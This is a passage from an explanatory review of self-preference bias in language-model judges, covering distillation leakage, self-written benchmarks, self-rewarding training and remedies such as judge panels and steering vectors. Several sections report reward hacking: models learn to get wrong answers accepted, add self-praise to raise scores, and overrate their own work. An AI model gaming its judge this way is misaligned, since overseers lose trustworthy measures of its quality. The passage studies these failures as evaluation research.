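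They then added this measure to a statistical model that already adjusted for quality, style and length. Sharing a family had raised the odds of support by about 35% (a coefficient of 0.299). Adding the measure reduced that increase to about 12% (0.116). The coefficient fell by 61% but remained statistically significant.

The team presents the 61% figure only as a description, and we can't conclude from it that familiarity causes that share of the favouritism. In this kind of model, adding a variable can change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. Similar training could also make a related model's text both easier for the judge to predict and more appealing to it, without one causing the other. Settling the question would require an experiment that varies how predictable an answer is to the judge while keeping its quality fixed.

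### When the judge's answers trained the author model

Two models can resemble each other without belonging to the same family. Developers often train a small "student" model on a stronger model's responses, a technique called distillation, and the student picks up some of the stronger model's style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when a relative of the model that wrote the training data later judges the student. They distinguish three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the data:

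- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because a developer built it by further training the other model or by training on its outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained separate student models on each set of answers, one from Mistral 7B and one from Qwen2.5-14B. They started from versions without instruction training, because that training might already have included other models' outputs. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two chat benchmarks.

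The preference leakage score measures how much two judges favor their own students. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% higher, in relative terms, than the midpoint of 45.95%. The same calculation for Gemini and its own student gives 16.9%, and the score is the average of the two, 18.4%. When the students are fairly evenly matched, as here, the score is close to the percentage-point gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student.

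The researchers then varied the relationship, using GPT and Gemini models with Mistral students.

| Judge's relationship to the model that wrote the training data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, close version | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
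| Same family, more distant version | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

Replacing the judge with a closely related model from the same family removed more than half of the effect, and using a more distant relative removed most of it. But the more distant models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also weaker judges. Noisy verdicts would lower the score too, so we can't attribute the whole drop to distance.

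In the inheritance tests, which matter more for tracing a model's origins, a student trained on the judge's answers generated the training data for a second student. The judges favoured the second student almost as strongly as the first, even when the two were trained on different prompts.

The effect was weak or absent for some pairs of judges. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the average score was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. When the team added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, its pairings with GPT-4o and Gemini scored 10% to 15%, but its pairing with Llama scored close to zero or below. The score compares two judges without a gold label, so it can't show which of them is biased. Human verdicts on 100 questions suggested that Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

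The judges did not seem to recognise their students' writing. When asked whether one of their students had written a response, they did about as well as chance or worse. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart identified the author of a response 82.4% of the time, so the training had left detectable differences in the text. When another model rewrote the responses to remove distinctive style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. These results support shared style as a cause and give little support to deliberate recognition.

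### Tests that the author model wrote

Even an unbiased judge can't correct for a test that suits one model. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each build a translation benchmark. Each model wrote 200 texts per language in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, for which models have little training data. All three models then translated the texts into English, and the model that had written them ranked the translations.

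Each model ranked first on its own benchmark. To separate the two possible causes, the researchers also scored the translations with an independent program, so that the model could influence the results only through the texts it had written. The table shows how many places higher each model ranked on its own benchmark than on the other two models' benchmarks.

| Model | Wrote the texts only | Wrote the texts and judged |
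|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

The two biases both seem to exist, but they don't simply add up, although Xu and colleagues conclude that they compound. When GPT-4.1 judged translations of texts written by people, it ranked itself 0.44 positions higher than the other models ranked it. The gap was smaller when GPT-4.1 had also written the texts.

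The advantage a model gets from writing the texts seems to come from repetition. In languages it handles poorly, a model repeats a few patterns of its own and translates them better than other models do. About 22% of Gemini's texts repeated short phrases many times. Keeping only the most varied texts reduced the advantage for all three models.

The combined bias was near zero for Gemini and Claude on chat prompts in English and Korean, but GPT-4.1 still placed itself about 0.2 positions higher, much as it did in Bemba. *Silencer* (2025) also reports that models can gain from benchmarks they wrote themselves. A developer who replaces only the judge therefore does not remove this source of bias.

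### Judges that make similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges give higher scores to models that behave like them, including models from other families. Their similarity measure adjusts for chance in the same way as Mancoridis and Hitzig's measure of how often a model agrees with itself.

Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were unrelated, both would be right on 49% of the questions and both would choose the same wrong option on another 3% (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3), so chance agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects their confidence.

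Models answered 8,707 hard questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Similarity between models was measured from their multiple-choice answers. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers of 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Scores rose steeply with a model's similarity to the judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, since strong judges resemble strong models. Adjusting for accuracy weakened the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, but it remained positive for every judge.

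A judge can favor a model from its own family over a more accurate one from another family. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, but on the multiple-choice version Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama 3.1 70B got 51%.

Shared mistakes alone could produce this result, without any preference for similar models. The study is also correlational, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without making it worse.

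### What counts as an independent judge?

Coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models are independent. When Kim and colleagues compared 71 models, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer only 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in a model's accuracy raised agreement by about 5.5 points. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly stated link, but they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the three most closely correlated pairs were all models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

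Distillation can create such links. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and improve their own models. If those exchanges went into training, a judge from one of these companies has an inheritance relationship with Claude, though it would also have learned from many other sources. Developers can also buy conversations from third parties, which Martindale describes as harder to stop than direct attacks in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). American developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026). It remains uncertain how common distillation from rivals is, according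 to News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026).

Knowing what a model's training data was about isn't enough to show that the model is a safe replacement. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), student models picked up their teacher models' value preferences from the teachers' answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions. Shared components may also matter. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* found that models within some families of image-reading models favoured each other's output, and suggests reused components and overlapping training data as the cause.

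Models with no known connection can still make the same errors if the task misleads them in the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a different kind of judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. Shared training could explain this, but the judges may also have all read the criteria too literally or lacked conventions that the human raters knew.

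Testing a second judge on the task is a better way to assess its independence than looking at its model family. Suppose a developer has 100 dangerous replies that the author model wrote and later approved. A model from the same family that approves 40 of them is a more useful second judge than an outside model that approves 80, provided it doesn't reject many more safe replies. This test needs gold labels, and it would miss a shared preference for a style, which shows up only when several judges grade the same answers. Without either check, a model from another family with no known training link to the author model is the safer guess, but the evidence for choosing it is weaker than the usual advice suggests.

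## What happens when a model is revised or trained on its own grades?

A wrong grade on a benchmark makes the score inaccurate. When the grade is used to choose which draft to keep or how to adjust a model's weights, the error also affects what the model writes next. In self-refinement, a model criticises and rewrites a single answer while its weights stay the same. Self-rewarding training changes the weights, using the model's grades to select which of its own answers it learns to imitate.

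### Criticising and rewriting an answer

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, gave an early account of how self-refinement can go wrong. Their loop has five steps:

1. The model answers a request.
2. It reads its answer and lists the errors, which add up to a score.
3. It rewrites the answer to fix those errors.
4. It scores the rewrite in the same way and keeps it only if the score is higher.
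5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, seeing only the latest answer and criticism each time.

In the main test, six models translated 400 sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. A minor error cost one point and a major error five, down to a minimum of −25. The researchers defined bias as the model's own score minus a reference score, which usually came from a program that compares a translation with a human one. For a small sample of Yoruba sentences, a graduate student marked the errors by hand, with these results:

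| Model | Points by which it overrated its translations at first | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The translations had not measurably improved, so the models' scores had risen without good reason. In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that used to be diabetic as one about rats that had developed diabetes. Two rewrites changed "at this point" to "presently" and "added" to "elaborated" but left the main error in place. GPT-4's score for the translation rose from −11 to 0, meaning it found nothing left to fix, while the human score stayed at −11.

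These figures don't isolate self-preference, because they don't show how the same judges would score equally bad translations by other models. The rule in step 4 also inflates the scores, because it keeps rewrites the judge overrates and discards those it underrates. The measured bias would therefore grow even if the judge's errors were random.

Self-refinement worked better when the errors were easy to find. In another test, the models had to write a text using about 30 given words. GPT-3.5 used all of them in about 2% of its first attempts and about 20% by the fifth round. Progress then stalled, and the model's estimate of its progress had risen faster than its actual progress. GPT-4 started at about 40% but had more trouble finding the few words it had missed.

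The translations did improve when the criticism came from a program that could see a correct translation. The models could therefore make useful corrections, but their own criticism limited them. All of these models are now obsolete, so the size of the bias is weak evidence of how biased current models are.

### How selection magnifies a small error

Self-refinement compares two versions at a time, but a developer can also have a model write many answers and keep the one with the highest grade. The more answers the model writes, the more likely it is that a grading mistake determines which answer has the highest grade.

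Suppose a model answers the question about chest tightness many times. It tells the user to go to hospital in 95% of its replies and blames heartburn in the other 5%. The judge correctly gives the hospital replies 9 out of 10, but it gives the heartburn replies 10 when they deserve 2. Its scores are only 0.4 points too high on average. But if the highest-scoring of n replies is chosen, the chance that it blames heartburn is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

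| Replies to choose from | Chance that a heartburn reply wins | Winner's average grade | Winner's average true quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9.05 | 8.65 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 19% | 9.19 | 7.70 | 1.48 |
| 16 | 56% | 9.56 | 5.08 | 4.48 |
| 32 | 81% | 9.81 | 3.36 | 6.45 |

When the judge chooses among several replies, the order of its grades matters more than the size of its error. If it gave the heartburn replies 8 points, it would still overrate them by 6, but one could win only if there were no hospital reply among the candidates. Choosing from several replies would then make the result safer.

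Xu and colleagues measured this effect on translations from Yoruba. As the number of samples rose from 1 to 32, the bias in LLaMA2-7B's grade for its top choice rose from 8.75 to 20.9 points. Two other open models showed smaller increases. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, which wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judged them. The model approved about 47% of single programs and about 88% of its top choices from each set of 16. The share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

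### Turning grades into a reward

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) based a training method on this kind of selection. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading responses. In each later round, a separate model wrote new requests. The model in training wrote four responses to each, graded every response three times on a scale of 0 to 5, and averaged the three grades.

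The responses with the highest and lowest grades formed a pair, unless they tied. Training on thousands of these pairs made the model more likely to write responses like the higher-graded ones and less likely to write responses like the lower-graded ones. The updated model then wrote and graded the responses in the next round.

Two rounds raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.94% to 15.38% and then to 20.44%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, not the model itself. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, which suggested to Yuan and colleagues that the method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge. They also expected the gains to level off eventually. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge its solutions step by step.

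Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, combined self-grading with physicians' checklists. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 HealthBench questions and tested it on the 1,000 hardest, and GPT-4.1 judged the test answers.

| Judge during training | Score on the hardest questions |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.147 |
| A frozen copy of the original model | 0.446 |
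| The model itself, updated as it trained | 0.486 to 0.500 |

Checking an answer against a physician's checklist is often easier than writing a good answer. Having one model both write and check the answers also halved the number of processors used.

The improvement over the frozen judge is modest and comes from a single benchmark. The trained model's answers also became longer and less clear. Because the checklists for training and testing came from the same source, a model could gain points by covering more items without giving better advice overall.

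Developers already use such methods in large models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the network that writes the answers also grades them, using checklists, on tasks that a program can't check. Training improves both skills together. The report calls the resulting scores highly robust but gives no figures to support this. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 also seem to use checklist-like criteria in training or data preparation.

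### Why a biased judge can still be a useful teacher

Before training, Qwen3-32B gave its own answers to the hardest questions a score of 0.288, almost twice the 0.147 that GPT-4.1 gave them. Kimi K2 gave them 0.250, so most of the excess may come from weaker judges being more lenient. Training still worked because it depends on the differences between the grades.

Ye and colleagues used a common training method that samples a group of answers to each question and compares them with one another:

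Advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers earn 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, their advantages, or differences from the average, are −3, −1, +1 and +3. Adding 3 points to all four leaves these differences unchanged. A judge that gives all its own answers the same bonus would therefore look biased in comparisons with other models but would train itself as well as an unbiased judge.

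A constant bonus that a model gives its own answers matters if training also compares those answers with another model's. It also matters when the next step depends on whether an answer meets a fixed standard. In self-refinement, for example, a lenient judge may find no errors to correct.

Self-preference may also vary between answers. If it comes from familiar wording, a model will overrate its most predictable answers the most, and training will favour them. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for self-rewarding training, using a reward that also favours predictable answers. That reward is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to its own answer, so the results don't automatically apply to written grades.

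### When training makes the model worse

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of Yuan and colleagues' method on safety questions, using GPT-5's verdicts as the gold labels. The average quality of Qwen2.5-7B's answers rose from 86.6% to 90.1%, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 89.9% to 92.2%, but Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 88.6% to 45.4%.

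Llama 3.2 3B had started with good answers but was a less reliable judge of them than Llama 3.1 8B, agreeing with GPT-5 71.8% of the time compared with 84.8%. To test whether unreliable grades cause such a decline, the researchers reversed some of Llama 3.1 8B's correct verdicts. When agreement started at 80.6%, quality rose by 0.3 points over three rounds. When it started at 72.1%, quality fell by 13.3 points, and when it started at 17.0%, quality fell to 11.6%. The level of agreement below which training does harm differs between models.

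After the first update, nearly all of the loss in quality came from updating the judge along with the author model. Two versions of the training started with 72.1% agreement and shared that update. Quality then fell by a further 12.8 points when the model continued to judge itself, but by only 0.1 points when the judge stayed fixed.

Ye and colleagues got the opposite result, with their updated judge outperforming the frozen one. The two findings are compatible because the same weights produce both the answers and the grades. Zhu and colleagues prove that a single small update for better answers can also improve the grading, while one based on bad grades can make the grading worse. Ye and colleagues' model had reliable checklists, and its agreement with physicians did not decline during training. The proof covers only one update, so it doesn't show how a full training run will end.

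The collapse doesn't require favouritism either. Zhu and colleagues chose at random which correct verdicts to reverse, without regard to style or authorship.

Zhou studied a different failure, in which a model learns to get its answers accepted by the judge without getting more of them right. Qwen3-4B answered school maths problems in a format that left little room for reasoning, judged its answers without an answer key, and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected ones. After two rounds, the share of its answers that it accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the acceptance rate was not inflated.

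After training, the model's wrong answers were more convincing to judges. A frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. For Gemma 3 12B, which had no part in the training, the rate rose from 76% to 92%, and for Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 48% to 57%. The model had therefore learned to exploit weaknesses that judges from different families share, which self-preference alone would not explain.

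The reported pass rate can exceed the true accuracy only if the judge passes wrong answers, so the gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. When Qwen3-4B could reason at length, its accuracy was about 84%, so the limit was about 16 points and the actual gap was 9. High accuracy kept the gap down, but the judge still passed 54% of the wrong answers. The outcome also varies by chance. In three of five runs with Gemma 3 12B, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no clear change in accuracy. In the other two, it did not rise.

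Qwen3-4B could have caught most of these errors, because it solved 93% of the problems when it couldn't see the proposed answer. When Zhou used these independent solutions to decide which answers to reward, none of about 380 wrong answers passed. Even with these reliable grades, the author model's maths accuracy stayed flat in this short training run.

### Outside judges can be fooled too

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models against separate judges with fixed weights. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Larger judges from the same family were fooled less, but no judge produced a clear gain in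 accuracy.

A separate judge therefore doesn't prevent the problem, often called reward hacking. It does avoid the danger Zhu and colleagues found, where the judge gets worse along with the answers.

### Checklist rewards with weak and strong judges

Three studies from 2026 examined reward hacking with checklists. In all three, the judge was a different model from the one being trained, so they are only indirect evidence about self-judging.

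Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they looked at which checklist items the answers had newly earned credit for. They counted a credit as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

| Subject | Wrong new credits, weak judge | Wrong new credits, strong judge |
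|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical items. The share is much higher among new credits, partly because training favors answers that the judge wrongly credits. But a judge that grades borderline items inconsistently can also give them new credit by chance, so the rise in this share during training is better evidence of reward hacking than its level.

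Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or made a point that was only related to the criterion.

Even with the strong judge, training did not guarantee better answers. Judges given the checklist preferred the answers written after training, but judges without it preferred the earlier ones. The later answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise. Ye and colleagues' self-graded model also wrote longer, less clear answers, so it may have a similar loss in quality despite its high HealthBench score.

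The study shows that a judge's accuracy matters a lot, and it should also matter when a model judges itself. The study can't show whether a model would exploit its own grading mistakes faster than another judge's, or what happens when the judge changes during training.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

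Judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias in a judge's scores while true quality stays flat or falls. Since nobody can observe true quality directly, the researchers added a known bias. They trained Qwen3-4B with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge and gave a bonus of 0.5 to any answer that contained self-praise. Comparing the scores with and without the bonus showed how much of a gain came from the added bias.

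The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus and 36.1 after training with it. This bias did harm because only some answers earned the bonus. In two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset, reward hacking never appeared, perhaps because the model rarely wrote anything that earned the bonus. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that, outside such experiments too, models in training can learn to insert self-praise to raise a judge's score.

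"Self-praise" here means only that an answer praises itself. The judge was a different model and gave no credit for authorship, so the experiment can't show how strong a real self-preference bias would be. It does show that the biases that would matter in self-judging are those that favour some of a model's answers over others.

### Hiding part of the checklist

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make reward hacking harder by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the checklist items at each training step. The judge scored all answers to a question on the same items, so their rewards remained comparable. The team trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check progress on separate benchmarks.

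With the full checklist, Claude's score for Qwen3-8B's medical answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. A constant bias in either judge could not make the two scores move in opposite directions.

| Items left out | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average over steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average over steps 400–600 |
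|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Hiding items mainly slowed the later decline and barely changed the best score. A developer with a good outside judge could do about as well by stopping training near the peak.

The study does not show whether the method helps when a model judges its own output, because GPT-4o-mini was not the model being trained. The method may stop a model from relying on a single badly worded item. But a model that attributes an hour of chest tightness to probable heartburn could misjudge every item that depends on that assumption, regardless of which items remain on the checklist.

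## What reduces the bias, and by how much?

Hiding checklist items changes how a model learns from its grades, while other remedies change the grading itself by adding judges, disguising the output, altering the judge or correcting its scores. Developers need changes like these because starting a fresh context doesn't change the judge's weights, and hiding the author's name does little when the judge responds to the text itself.

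A judge can show less bias without judging better. A judge that always votes against its own answer shows no self-preference, but it is wrong whenever its answer is the better one. A useful remedy has to remove the judge's wrong votes for itself and keep the right ones.

### Panels of judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of a panel, which replaces one large judge with several smaller models from different families and combines their verdicts. On six datasets, the panel did better than the large judge, showed less bias towards particular models, and cost less than a seventh as much.

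If a panel averages its scores, adding judges reduces the effect of any one judge's favouritism. If one of five judges adds five points, the average rises by one. A majority vote can do better, because the author model's vote changes the result only when the other judges split evenly. Suppose a model passes 38% of its own failures and four outside judges each pass 10% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority passes only about 2% of the failures. If the four outside judges always make the same mistakes, a majority passes 10%.

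Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five models, one from each family, that judged by majority vote. The table shows the overestimation ratio for code when each model judges its own programs alone and when the whole panel judges them.

| Author of the programs | Ratio as sole judge | Ratio with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
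| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Four of the five ratios fell significantly. On the instructions that a program can check, none of the five changes was significant, although GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10.

The panel's remaining ratio of 4.18 for GPT-5 probably reflects failures that are hard for every judge to spot more than favouritism, since GPT-5 has only one vote in five. Similarly, the ratios of 0.41 and 0.48 for Gemma and Llama may reflect failures that are easier to catch rather than a bias against those models. Shared errors also limit what a panel can do, because a majority that makes the same mistake outvotes a judge that doesn't.

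The choice of panel members matters, but the evidence on how to choose them is weak. Pombal and colleagues conclude that panels work mainly because they include accurate judges and, to a lesser extent, because they mix model families. Their analysis of 2,497 possible panels doesn't support this, because it relates a panel's make-up to the average self-preference of its individual members rather than to the panel's verdicts. That average was also higher in panels with more accurate members.

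A panel can also leave out each model's vote on its own output. In the clinical ranking by Ansari and colleagues, this was enough to make two models swap places. But it can introduce a new distortion. If four judges give every answer 7 points and a strict fifth gives every answer 6, most answers average 6.8, but the strict judge's own answers average 7 because it doesn't vote on them. Subtracting each judge's average from its scores before combining them solves this.

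Acharya and Pan (2026), in *RoPoLL*, prove that one judge that fails systematically, for example by refusing to grade, can shift a plain average arbitrarily far, however large the panel. On a fixed scale the shift is limited, so one judge in five can move an average on a ten-point scale by at most two points. Acharya and Pan use an average that resists outlying scores, much as a median does. In tests with 13 judges, it beat the plain average by about 19% on one kind of corrupted verdict, but the plain average was best when judges were only imprecise. A self-preference bonus of a few points may be too small for such a method to catch.

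Pombal and colleagues also found that removing checklist items on which judges in a panel often disagreed reduced self-preference on the checkable instructions. But physicians often disagree about emergency referrals, so a medical benchmark that dropped its disputed items could lose some of the most important ones.

### Rewording the output

If a judge favours text that it recognises as its own, changing the wording should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng tested this with questions about stories and articles of about 4,200 words. Five models each chose one of four answers and explained the choice. The same models then judged pairs of these responses, one right and one wrong, and the researchers kept only verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped.

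The strongest model, DeepSeek-V3, should have won 66% of its comparisons but picked itself in 73%. When its own answer was wrong, it was a worse judge than two Llama 4 models that were less accurate overall. In such cases, judges were also much more likely to prefer an answer they identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63.

When another model replaced just two words in a judge's own explanation with synonyms, the judge chose the correct rival answer significantly more often. The synonyms did not noticeably harm the explanations. Human raters found the two versions equally good in 500 examples, and judges reacted much less to the same changes when neither answer was their own. Rewriting programs in a different style, without changing what they did, also made two Llama judges more accurate when judging their own faulty code.

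Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove all difference in style by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, but self-preference rose. With both answers in the judge's own style, the main remaining difference was what they claimed, and the judge chose the claim it agreed with. If a model rewrites the ambulance reply in its own words, both replies about chest tightness will sound alike, but only one will match its diagnosis of heartburn. A judge may also write a less convincing paraphrase when it disagrees with the answer, which would separately raise self-preference.

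Wording mattered as well as belief. When the researchers swapped the explanations, the three larger judges became more likely to choose the rival's correct option, because it now came with an explanation they had written.

Replacing words with synonyms can therefore remove only the part of the bias that depends on wording. The method requires an extra model to edit the text and knowledge of which answer the judge wrote. The reported gain also comes from cases where the judge's own answer was wrong. A judge that became biased against all its own answers would improve on those cases too.

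Some of the judges may have had little favouritism to remove. Roytburg and colleagues applied their stand-in control to this task and found an excess of about 6 to 8 points for Llama 4 Scout, but a negative figure for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

### Steering the judge's activations

While a model reads a text, it produces lists of numbers called activations, which determine what it writes next. Researchers can change the model's behaviour by adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for a steering vector that would stop a judge from favouring its own output.

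Llama 3.1 8B compared its summaries of 1,000 news articles with GPT-3.5's, and three models from other families supplied the gold labels. The team built vectors in two ways. One method subtracted the average activations for biased verdicts from the average for unbiased verdicts. The other adjusted the vector step by step until it made the biased judge choose the rival summary. For comparison, the team also fine-tuned the judge on examples of good and bad verdicts.

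Steering reversed up to 97% of the judge's wrong votes for itself, but it also reversed many correct votes. The last column of this table applies the paper's rates to a hypothetical judge that makes 100 comparisons. The judge votes for itself wrongly in 30 and correctly in another 30, and it correctly votes for its rival in the remaining 40.

| Change to the judge | Wrong votes for itself reversed | Right votes for itself reversed | Right votes for the rival reversed | Correct votes in the example |
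|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 70 |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% | 78 |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% | 64 |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% | 65 |

In this example, steering corrects twice as many biased votes as fine-tuning but makes the judge less accurate, while fine-tuning makes it more accurate. The averaged vector mostly pushes the judge towards the other answer. Steering would be the better choice only for a judge that wrongly votes for itself much more often.

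Barzdukas and colleagues also tried a prompt that warned the judge about self-preference, and it reversed none of the wrong votes. According to their table, the same prompt reversed every vote in which the judge correctly chose its own output, which is odd enough to suggest a mistake in that row. The study covers one small judge and one task. Steering requires access to a model's internals, so a developer who uses a closed model through a paid service can't apply it.

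### Equal pairs and five separate choices

Another way to measure the bias is to compare only equally good answers, so that a fair judge has no reason to prefer its own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer on a ten-point scale, and the team treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. The scoring cost $77.81, while the team estimated that human raters would have cost at least $5,000.

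Each model then judged pairs of equal answers in both orders:

Bias = share of pairs in which it chooses its own answer both times − the same share for a chosen target answer in pairs by other models

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target answer in 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly disfavoured them.

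The subtraction corrects for less than Yang and colleagues suggest. Either answer in a pair by other models can be the target, so the second share is about half the rate at which the judge gives a consistent verdict. Subtracting it adjusts for inconsistent verdicts but not for the judge's preferences, so a judge that writes long answers and prefers them would still show a positive bias. The answers in each pair may also not be very equal in quality, since the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer.

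The remedy from the same study is to change the prompt so that the judge chooses the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of naming an overall winner straight away. The answer that wins at least three of the five choices wins overall. The idea is that a familiar style should influence the judge less on five narrow questions than on one broad one.

In four models with a strong bias, the method reduced it by 31.5% on average. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, to about 9 points, so the average reduction for the other three was only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the team calculated the overall average. The judges could still recognise the better answer when the difference was large, but the evidence is weaker for close pairs, where bias matters most. The method needs no training, though the longer verdicts cost more.

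Asking for more reasoning is a weaker remedy. Telling the same four models to explain their verdict before giving it sometimes raised the bias slightly. Pombal and colleagues varied two judges' reasoning effort on the checkable instructions and found no clear reduction either. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort and 1.60 at high effort, with very wide intervals. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose from 0.98 at its default setting to 1.63 at high effort, while its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. Reasoning may have helped it catch other models' failures more than its own.

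### Recalibrating scores by consensus

A developer can also leave the verdicts alone and change how much they count. *UDA* does this with Elo ratings, a system from chess that updates a player's rating after every game:

New rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

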